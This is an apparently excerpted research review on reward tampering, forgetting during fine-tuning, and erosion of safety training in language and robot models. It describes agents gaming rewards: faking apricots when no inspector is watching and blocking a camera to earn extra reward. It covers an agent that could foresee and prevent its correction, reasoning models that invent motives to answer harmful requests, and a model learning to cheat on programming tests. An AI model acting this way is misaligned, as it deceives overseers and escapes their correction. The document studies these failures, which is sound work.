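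The inspector may create a new problem, though. If the camera shows whether the inspector is in the room, the agent can use this as a task signal and learn to deliver real apricots when the inspector is there and fakes when the room is empty. It will keep both behaviours because they don't conflict.

Arbital considers a more ambitious correction. Each time the agent gains new abilities and new ways to cheat, the trainers use an extra signal to mark its fakes as fake. Later they switch this signal off and change the algorithm, hoping the agent has learned a general rule against faking and will apply it to methods it has never tried. The trainers can't end training there, because the agent must keep getting better at delivering apricots. But if they continued with the old reward alone, faking would be rewarded again and the training would erase the correction.

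Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, comments on the page that such an agent might learn to avoid only its own interference with the reward. If someone else began tampering with the button, he would expect more from an agent that had learned to care about the apricot as a cause of what the camera shows. Arbital suggests looking for a way to identify that cause in a causal model of the world, but offers no method. Yudkowsky still thought the simpler approach was worth trying because nobody had tried it.

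### Blue cells and a blocked camera

Scott Alexander's blue-minimising robot moves forward, scans what is in front of it with a camera, and fires a laser at any area where the blue in the image exceeds a threshold. If someone gives it colour-reversing glasses or shows it a blue hologram, it fires anyway, and the amount of blue in the world doesn't fall. Alexander concluded that it was a mistake to call it a blue-minimising robot, because it only executes a program. Corrective training wouldn't change the robot, since it doesn't learn, so its makers would have to rewrite the program.

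In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a robot that has learned through rewards to shoot blue things, which are cancer cells that doctors have dyed. The dye is imperfect, so some healthy cells are blue and some cancer cells are not. The robot can detect other features, such as how the cells change, and it works out that its reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer. It then acts cautiously and asks its programmers which goal they meant. Armstrong says that none of this would happen naturally and that designers would have to build it in.

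Whether ordinary training could correct the robot depends on where the reward comes from. Suppose a lab test gives 1 point for each cancer cell the robot destroys and takes away 1 point for each healthy cell. The blue dye has coloured 90 of 100 cancer cells and 20 healthy cells. Shooting everything blue earns 90 − 20 = 70 points, while shooting only cancer cells earns 100, so a second training stage with this reward could teach the robot the difference. With a perfect dye, both rules would earn 100 points, so the reward would not favour either.

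The second stage would work because the robot's sensors can tell the cells apart, whereas they can't tell a perfect fake apricot from a real one. But if the early layers of its network kept only the colour, the robot would face the same kind of conflict as the robot with the marked lids. And if the reward came from a sensor that measures blue, more training would only make the robot better at shooting blue things.

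In 2015 Armstrong proposed another example, which *DQN agent in toy control problem* implements. A robot on a five-by-seven grid can push six blocks, and each block it pushes into a hole in the bottom right corner may earn a reward of 1. The designers want only one block in the hole. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the episode when a block goes in, unless another block in that row obstructs its view.

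In the program, each block earns the reward with a probability of 0.8, so the intended behaviour is worth 0.8 on average. A robot that leaves one block in front of the camera and pushes the other five in would earn 4.0. Random exploration and Q-learning are enough in principle to find this strategy, without any understanding of cameras. According to the page, a DQN learner seemed to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions and, by 30,000 actions, to put one in the bottom row first. The page also says it's hard to tell what the network was doing, so this is an anecdote rather than a controlled result.

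This behaviour should be the easiest of the three to correct. The robot observes the entire board, including the block in front of the camera. If the trainers also read the board and rewarded only the first block in a second stage, blocking the camera would gain the robot nothing. The board looks the same at the start of both stages, so the stages conflict and the robot would lose the old strategy, which in this case is what the trainers want. A correction that relied on the same camera would fail because the camera doesn't record the extra blocks.

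### Would richer experience be enough?

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about rewards from sensors. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. The rewards would be *grounded*, meaning they come from measurable things in the world, such as costs, exam results or energy use. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step count into one reward. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and the network would be adjusted whenever this feedback showed that the reward was wrong.

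This plan addresses some of the problems above. An agent with several signals gets more experience of cases where a shortcut doesn't achieve the real goal. A step tracker attached to a paint shaker might record 10,000 steps while the user's heart rate stays at its resting level, so an agent whose reward depended on both would not be rewarded for those steps. User feedback is also a form of continuous corrective training. Silver said in an interview that an agent making too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change its behaviour, although he doesn't claim to have all the answers.

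Steven Byrnes gives the paint shaker example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), where he objects to the plan. He argues that every signal on the list is still a measurement, which a capable enough agent could produce without the result. It could force the user to exercise, or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. He calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit", since choosing among a hundred such signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something harmful.

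Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such problems today by stopping the agent, changing the reward and training again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. It would fail with an agent that plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. He also notes that an agent chooses its plans using learned predictions of reward, which can be wrong in new situations even when the reward itself is right. People who avoid an addictive drug similarly act on a learned judgement against something their brains would reward.

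The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable the agent is. The block-pushing robot has one way to cheat, and its designers know about it. Byrnes worries about agents with options that nobody has listed, and for those agents Silver and Sutton's sketch relies on the user noticing the problem in time. Adding more signals makes cheating harder, but the easiest way to satisfy them all may still not be the one the user wanted.

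Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, defends raw sensor data from another direction. Mark Ring argues that all knowledge consists of predictions about what one would sense after acting in a certain way. "My keys are in my pocket" means roughly "if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys". He calls such a prediction a *forecast*. It specifies a way of behaving, when that behaviour can start and stop, and a quantity to add up along the way. If c is the amount at each step and z a final amount when the behaviour stops at step k, the forecast in state s is

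$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{k-1} + z_k\,]$$

If c = 1 for every step forward and z = 0, the forecast for walking to the nearest wall is the number of steps to it. Forecasts can also predict other forecasts. In a thought experiment, Ring builds twelve layers of forecasts, starting from pixels, touch and force sensors and a few simple actions, and arrives at something like knowledge of walls, doorways, rooms and floor plans.

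For the jar robot, a useful forecast would be whether a lid will move after a slight clockwise twist. If all jars look alike, half of them open clockwise, and a wrong twist does no damage, the robot's estimated probability that the lid will move is 0.5 before it touches a jar and close to 0 or 1 after one try. Ring's agent includes its latest forecasts in its description of the current state, so it could retain that result and choose the right direction.

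The same idea makes the apricot harder to fake. "There is an apricot on the plate" would include predictions about how the apricot feels when the agent presses it and what is inside when the agent cuts it open, and a painted wooden ball would fail both tests. But Ring chose all the forecasts in his example by hand, and he doesn't explain how an agent could decide which ones to learn and which to pursue. Knowing what an apricot is also doesn't give the agent a reason to deliver one. If its reward depended on a high reading from a touch sensor, the agent could use the same knowledge to find something that feels like an apricot but is easier to get.

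## Forgetting in large pretrained models

Most of the learners described so far started from random weights and were trained only on the tasks in the experiment. A large language model or robot model has already learned a great deal before it receives its first reward, and its developers usually want to add a skill without losing the others. They can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers from a person or another model, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. For a language model, the prompt is the observation and the answer is the action.

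Since 2025 several groups have reported that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Their critics reply that it still causes plenty.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They trained the language model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

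A cautious training run forgets less but also learns less, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while the old scores hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the old scores fell as the new one rose, most steeply in maths. Using a larger model didn't reduce this forgetting on the chemistry questions, where versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all had the same trade-off.

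To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so that 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

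The KL divergence between the starting policy and the fine-tuned one, measured on the digit images, was the best predictor of forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

A small example shows why the two methods end up at different distances from the start. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, half the time. Otherwise it gives one of two correct answers, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. Discarding the wrong answers leaves B at 80% and C at 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to this filtered policy, which is the closest fully correct policy to the starting one. A teacher's examples might instead always give C. The table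 compares the outcomes when a 1% chance of another answer remains:

| Training | A | B | C | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered version of the starting policy | 1% | 79% | 20% | 1.61 |
| Exact softmax policy gradient | 1% | 96% | 3% | 1.72 |
| Teacher who always answers C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 3.83 |

The second row uses the update rule from the lever example. It doesn't reach the filtered policy because the more probable of two correct answers gets the larger update, as in Geodesic's toy model. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the filtered answers exactly, which a single gradient step doesn't do. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. Still, in this example the policy gradient ends up much closer to the starting policy than the teacher's pupil does.

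Two further tests support Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. In the toy problem, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting policy, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods that differed in whether the model learned from its own current answers and whether it learned from wrong answers. Only the first difference affected forgetting. Supervised training can therefore protect old skills too if its examples stay close to what the model already does, and the protection doesn't come from the reward. They can't yet explain why a large shift on the new task damages the old skills.

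### Forward and reverse KL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in other models. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
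| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, reinforcement learning | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

At first this seems to contradict a standard argument about KL divergence. The divergence between a target p and a policy q depends on the order in which one compares them:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

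Supervised fine-tuning reduces the forward version, because its examples come from the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces a reverse version, because its answers come from the policy. (The KL divergence in *RL's Razor* is a different comparison, between the fine-tuned policy and the starting one.)

Suppose the target for the jar robot is to turn lids clockwise 49.5% of the time and counter-clockwise 49.5% of the time, and to pull them straight up 1% of the time. Neither of these two policies matches it:

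| Policy | Clockwise | Counter-clockwise | Straight up | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One-sided | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out policy. It heavily penalises the one-sided policy for almost never turning a lid counter-clockwise, which the target does half the time. Reverse KL favours the one-sided policy, because it penalises actions that the target rarely takes, such as pulling the lid straight up. By this argument, reinforcement learning should be the method that drops old behaviours.

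Chen and colleagues show in a simulation that whether the standard argument holds depends on the starting policy. Their target is a curve with two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. The argument held when the policy started as a single hump over the old knowledge. By the time this policy covered 90% of the new hump, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

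In the next experiment, the policy had two humps of its own, and the second started partway towards the new target. Reverse KL moved the second hump into place and left the first largely intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old knowledge. Forward KL's samples all came from the new task, so each one counted as evidence for the second hump and shifted weight away from the first. With a lower learning rate, forward KL forgot less but failed to learn the new task.

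Chen and colleagues argue that large models resemble the two-humped policy because they can already do something close to most new tasks. However, reverse KL also began to forget when the researchers started the second hump 4 to 6 units from its target instead of 3.

They also tested which part of reinforcement learning protects language models from forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Training on answers the model had generated recently mattered more. Supervised training on correct answers generated before training began still caused severe forgetting, but the model forgot little or nothing when it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

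The first of these results is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. A model's own correct answers are a sample from the filtered policy, which is the correct policy closest to the starting one, so training on them should keep the model close to where it started. But a Llama model with a billion weights, trained this way on general knowledge, ended with a KL divergence of 39.3 from its starting policy, compared with 4.1 under reinforcement learning. Perhaps it learned its few sample answers too precisely, since it had at most five per question and went through them twice.

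Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence predicted forgetting less well than Shenfeld and colleagues had reported, with a correlation of 0.52. When the same Llama model learned general knowledge from a stronger model's answers, its KL divergence was higher (48.4) than when it learned from its own, but it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

The correlation may be low partly because it pools three training tasks. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no loss, while supervised training on instructions produced a KL divergence of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points. KL divergence may be good for ranking different ways of learning one task, even if its values aren't comparable between tasks.

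### Robot models with and without replay

Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on one new task, whereas *Simple Recipe Works* trained robot models on many in a row. It used GRPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each matrix of pretrained weights, W₀, and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B can be 4,096 × 32 and A can be 32 × 4,096. Training then adjusts 1.6% as many numbers as W₀ contains.

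With this method, the model forgot very little on the other suites, as on LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Object, the success rate rose from about 56% to 93.2%, with 1.0 point of forgetting. On a suite of longer tasks, it rose from 83% to 89.8%, and performance on earlier tasks improved slightly as the model learned later ones. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the camera, the lighting or the order of tasks changed.

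Removing any one of the three ingredients ruined the result on LIBERO-Spatial:

| Version | Final success | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 |

The small network's average success fell from about 67% to 13%, even though its forgetting score looks mild. The network lost most of its skill at the later tasks before it trained on them. The forgetting score doesn't count that loss because it is measured from the success rate just after training on each task.

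LoRA may have limited forgetting for some reason other than the low rank of its updates. When the rank was raised from 32 to 512, the updates had almost the same average effective rank as those from full training, yet forgetting was still only 0.6 points. Full training changed the weights about ten times as much by one measure of total size, and much more unevenly across layers. LoRA isn't always necessary, since Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting from reinforcement learning with full-rank updates, though only after one new task.

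*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reached a similarly optimistic conclusion with imitation learning, but its models needed replay. It trained two large robot models, Pi0 and GR00T, on the ten tasks of each LIBERO suite in sequence. On LIBERO-Object without replay, Pi0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75. EWC reduced Pi0's drop to 61 points and didn't help GR00T. Replaying 1,000 stored samples per task, about 20% of the data, almost eliminated forgetting in both.

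The table gives averages over all four suites with this larger buffer:

| Model | Success rate | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T, pretrained | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| Pi0, pretrained | 76.8% | −1.6 |
| Small network (diffusion policy) | 69.6% | 12.7 |
| Small network (transformer) | 58.5% | 24.5 |

The success rates probably measure performance on each task just after the model trained on it. Without replay, Pi0 had a 91% success rate and 70 points of forgetting, so the 91% can't be an average taken at the end of the sequence.

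With a 2% replay buffer, the large models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small networks lost 40 to 50. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for replay but didn't eliminate it. *Simple Recipe Works* reported only 1.0 point of forgetting on LIBERO-Object without any replay. The studies used different models, but the gap is so large that on-policy training probably explains much of it.

The imitation study also measured savings, meaning how much faster a model relearns a task than it first learned it. It used a buffer of only ten samples per task, so that each model forgot heavily, and then retrained the model on an old task starting from the updated vision and language layers. Pi0 regained its best score in 6% to 11% of the original training time. The small transformer needed 33% of the original time in one suite and more than the original time in the other three. A pretrained model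 can therefore score low on a task after sequential training even though it has mostly kept the skill.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the simulated results apply to real robots. They point out that the LIBERO tasks are similar to each other and that a model may already have been trained on them in pretraining. They also say that both robot studies scaled the robot's movements using statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, which wouldn't be available in advance for a robot in use.

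In their own tests, Zhu and colleagues trained a pretrained model on five tasks with one real robot arm and five with two, scoring each attempt from 0 to 100 for partial progress. After supervised training in sequence, the model averaged 31 on the one-arm tasks and 38 on the two-arm tasks. Adding replay raised both averages to 97, and a 2% buffer was enough to prevent forgetting on average. This confirms that supervised training needs replay outside simulation too. Zhu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, so the main claim of *Simple Recipe Works* remains untested on real robots.

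### Five tasks that reinforcement learning forgets

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that earlier tests of reinforcement learning were too easy, because models may have seen the old benchmarks during pretraining, which would make the skills easier to keep. They therefore chose five image-based tasks released between May and October 2025: medical questions, route finding, maths, visual puzzles and reading financial charts. The models assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers in these tasks than to those in an older set of tests.

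They trained models that accept images and text on the five tasks in turn. The table gives results for the model with 4 billion weights, averaged over all five tasks. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Final accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
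| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

The drop slightly understates the loss per task, because the average includes the last task, which the model had no time to forget. Training also weakened skills from pretraining, as the model's average across eleven scores on other tests fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 50.9% with GSPO.

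These figures show that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting. They are also consistent with the claim that it causes less forgetting than supervised training, which did worse in both comparisons. Some of the drop may also come from the answer format. One task requires a list of directions and others a letter, so a model could still understand an old task but answer it in the wrong format.

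Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the choice of prompts on which training measures KL divergence. The usual penalty compares the new policy with an older one on prompts from the current task. Forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved on prompts from the old tasks, which can be very different. In the earlier example with coloured jars, reversing the rule for green jars did about twelve times as much damage to behaviour on red jars as reversing the dimmer switch did, although the change measured on the new task would be the same in both cases.

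This need not contradict *RL's Razor*, which found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting. Its comparison was among runs trained on the same new task and given the same test of old skills, so the overlap between the tasks was much the same in every run, and a larger change on the new task usually meant a larger change on the old ones. Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit the KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language and robot models without one.

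If training did measure KL divergence on the old task, it could guarantee a limit on the loss. Let D be the average KL divergence per token (a short piece of text) between the old and new policies, measured on old prompts with answers written by the old policy. Let H be the maximum length of an answer and B the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. Luo and colleagues prove that the average reward on the old task can't change by more than

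$$B\sqrt{\frac{HD}{2}}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and D = 0.0002, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With D = 0.02 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Longer answers need a smaller D for the same limit.

Measuring D requires old prompts, which developers may not have kept. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) replaces it with a rule about the weights:

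1. After each task, find the weights in each part of the network that moved furthest during training.
2. Add them to a protected set, which grows with every task.
3. During the next task, penalise any movement of the protected weights.

If S is the protected set, the loss for the next task becomes

$$L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}|w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}|$$

This resembles EWC, but it judges a weight's importance by how far the weight has moved instead of by its Fisher information, which avoids extra computation. Luo and colleagues show that the two measures rank weights the same way on average if a further factor, which depends on the rewards and the noise in training, is similar across weights.

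Protecting a random set of weights instead gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO. Protecting the right weights but penalising the square of the movement, as EWC does, gave 57.4%. The pull of a squared penalty fades as a weight nears its old value, so many small changes can add up. CPO's 67.3% therefore depended on both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty.

CPO also had the highest final accuracy in models with 8 billion and 2 billion weights. Its accuracy dropped by only 1.8 points in the larger model but by 11.5 points in the smaller one. On the eleven other scores, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 64.3% after CPO, higher than before training.

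### Whether the tasks conflict

No experiment in this dispute rewards opposite answers to the same input. Shenfeld and colleagues use different prompts for the old and new tasks, and even their toy network receives an extra input of +1 for digits and −1 for clothing. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the target contains both humps, so a policy can match both. The robot models receive an instruction that names the task, and *Simple Recipe Works* calls this necessary. Luo and colleagues' tasks differ in both their images and their questions. All the forgetting in these studies was therefore avoidable in principle, and the results don't show how a large model would handle a true conflict.

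*RL's Razor* argues that when a new task has several solutions, reinforcement learning finds one close to the starting policy. This doesn't help when two behaviours conflict and only two answers are possible. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and its trainers want the other 99% of the time, only one policy meets the target, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 4.5 nats however the model is trained. Because the old and new prompts are also identical, a KL penalty on the new task protects the old behaviour only by preventing the model from learning the new one. CPO would force the same choice as EWC, because the weights it protects may be the ones that have to change.

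Reinforcement learning might still appear to forget less because it is slow to replace a strongly established behaviour. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer fails. If the model gives the newly rewarded answer 1% of the time, a group of 64 answers, the size Shenfeld and colleagues used, has a 47% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of five, which Chen and colleagues used, has a 5% chance. Supervised training would supply the correct answer every time. A fair comparison would measure forgetting once both methods had learned the new behaviour equally well.

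A large model can keep two opposed behaviours when the instruction distinguishes them, and on-policy training may well help, but existing tests give only indirect evidence. *Simple Recipe Works* did not include LIBERO-Goal, the suite in which the instruction matters most because every task has the same scene and objects. Du and colleagues' pretrained robot model, trained by imitation with a 1% buffer, forgot heavily on that suite. In the imitation study with a 20% buffer, GR00T lost only 2.3 points on it and Pi0 lost none.

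The closest experiment to a reversed reward is in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which rewards a language model for producing a particular string of text. In one condition, the model first receives supervised training on the opposite objective. This is only half of a reversal, because the model learns the first behaviour from examples, not rewards. The experiment also has a different purpose. It varies how likely the model is to produce the string before reinforcement learning begins. A full test would reward one answer and then its opposite, with and without an instruction that distinguishes the two stages, then check whether the model could still give the first answer when asked.

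## Safety training followed by other training

Suppose the jar robot is first trained to stop whenever a person's hand is near the lid, and is then rewarded for the number of jars it opens. If no hands appear in the second stage, the two stages don't conflict, and the robot can lose the safeguard only because the second stage changes weights that the safeguard also depends on. If hands do appear and the robot earns more by continuing than by stopping, the second stage rewards the opposite of what the first stage taught.

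Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, report honestly and ask before taking a risky step, and may then train them further on mathematics, programming or office work. This later training can weaken the safeguards whether or not it conflicts with them. Maths problems don't look like harmful requests, so if a model stops refusing harmful requests after maths training, the loss was avoidable. A reward for always completing the task can conflict with the safeguards by penalising the model for refusing or asking in the situations where it was trained to do so.

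### An early test of training order

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a safety task and then a skill task, or in the reverse order. All the training was supervised. The safety tasks were to recognise toxic statements about demographic groups (ToxiGen), to answer questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), and to respond well when someone objects to an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The skill tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two tests of common sense. Each task had 2,261 examples.

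Each cell below gives the loss on the safety task when it came first, then the loss on the skill when that came first, in percentage points:

| Safety task | With ARC | With CommonsenseQA | With CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.9 / 0.1 | 4.0 / −0.1 | 38.1 / 9.3 |
| BBQ | 43.5 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 13.5 / 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

The safety task lost more than the skill in all nine pairs. The average loss was 17.9 points for the safety tasks and 3.8 for the skills. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because some of the skill scores had less room to fall. CommonsenseQA 2.0 has two possible answers per question, and the model scored only about 61% on it after training, so a fall of about 11 points would have brought the score down to chance.

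The loss was also uneven across groups. After training on ToxiGen and then ARC, the model's accuracy fell by 6.9 points on average but by about 14 on statements about Muslims. Statements about Muslims had the largest loss after each of the three skills, and the losses on statements about Jewish and Native American people were always among the five largest of the 13 groups.

Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training leaves the weights in a more delicate position. If the second stage changes the weights by Δθ, the loss on the first task rises by roughly

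$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where H describes how sharply the first task's loss curves around the trained weights, and ρ is its curvature in the steepest direction. With a larger ρ, a change of the same size can do more damage. ToxiGen and BBQ had the largest values, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, although that figure rests on only six tasks.

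These safety tasks are mostly quizzes about harmful content. They don't test whether a model declines a harmful request, which is what most later studies measure.

### After training to reason or use tools

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models that had been through further reasoning training on maths, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the figure was between 60% and 95%, with a fairly low threshold for harm (2 on a scale of 1 to 5). The retrained models could still recognise harm, and labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked. In many cases, their written reasoning noted that a request was harmful and then supplied an innocent motive that the user had never mentioned.

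Some of those models had received only supervised training, some only reinforcement learning and some both. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Across five sets of harmful requests, supervised reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on maths and code lowered it by 3. This difference is in line with the earlier comparisons of forgetting.

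That average includes models that had little safety to lose. One of them gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest set before any reinforcement learning. A better comparison uses the four models that share the same 32-billion-weight starting point, which had already been trained as an assistant. Their rates of harmful answers on the largest set, with 1,000 requests, were:

| Model | Harmful answers |
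|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.7% |
| After supervised training (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After supervised training (s1.1) | 50.3% |

On this set, reinforcement learning did some damage, though still much less than supervised training did. On the four smaller sets, reinforcement learning changed the rate by no more than 2.5 points.

Ordinary tests may also miss a loss of safety training. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer questions with a search engine. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But when a diagnostic prompt made them search before they could refuse, their searches were much more harmful than those of the original models. The reward had favoured searches that closely match the question,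 and the habit of refusing first had hidden the effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a more visible loss. Models trained on harmless agent tasks refused harmful tasks less often and completed more of them.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected a similar result and found the opposite. His agents had simulated tools and mostly legitimate requests, such as freeing up disk space. A safe agent would check before deleting anything important. He trained four models of 7 to 14 billion weights on pairs of better and worse attempts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of rewards for new attempts. One round favoured safety and another favoured helpfulness. He measured how much of the safety training survived as

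$$\frac{\text{safety after both rounds} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

The average was 84%. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training, depending on the settings. Here, safety training was more durable than helpfulness training, the reverse of what Ung and colleagues found.

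Plaut suggests that the safe behaviour may already have been close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so the second round of training would have done little to change it. He also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The result comes from one benchmark and may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the agent would keep trying new ways to finish the task.

### When the reward favours breaking the rule

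In most of these studies, the later training was unrelated to the safeguard. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, however, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for breaking rules it had just learned. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on a written constitution with five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. This training used documents about the rules, example answers and reinforcement learning from a judge. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating.

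The model trained without the constitution went from cheating 3% of the time to 38% on one set of impossible programming tasks. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, but they kept to the rule best where the new reward did not apply. On short writing tasks, which were unlike anything in the second stage, they cheated about half as often as the model trained without it.

A second experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests were written in a particular style. Halfway through training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%, but by the end the two rates were about the same. The style acted as a task signal, and the original model's behaviour on plainly worded requests hardly changed.

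Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models' reasoning included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. The constitution-trained models had therefore not simply forgotten their rules. Reminding them of the constitution did not return their refusals to the earlier level.

### Teaching values before the rewards begin

Developers could also try to instil values earlier, such as during *midtraining*, which is further training on ordinary documents between pretraining and the stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used stories and articles about AI systems that face a choice between good and bad conduct. After assistant training, models trained on documents about good conduct throughout pretraining chose the bad option in 13.2% of test questions, compared with 15.2% when the documents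 appeared only in the last 1% of training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) applied the same idea to a model similar to its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

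The three models scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. On realistic chat tests, the two midtrained models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In one test, the model trained on documents about bad conduct behaved better. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tasks, which tested for rule-breaking and cheating, among other things. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment might make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

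### Weak generalisation or forgetting?

OpenAI's main finding is a difference between tests at the end of training. This does not show forgetting, which is a decline over time on the same test. If a lesson never affected the model's behaviour on agent tasks, the model can't have forgotten it there.

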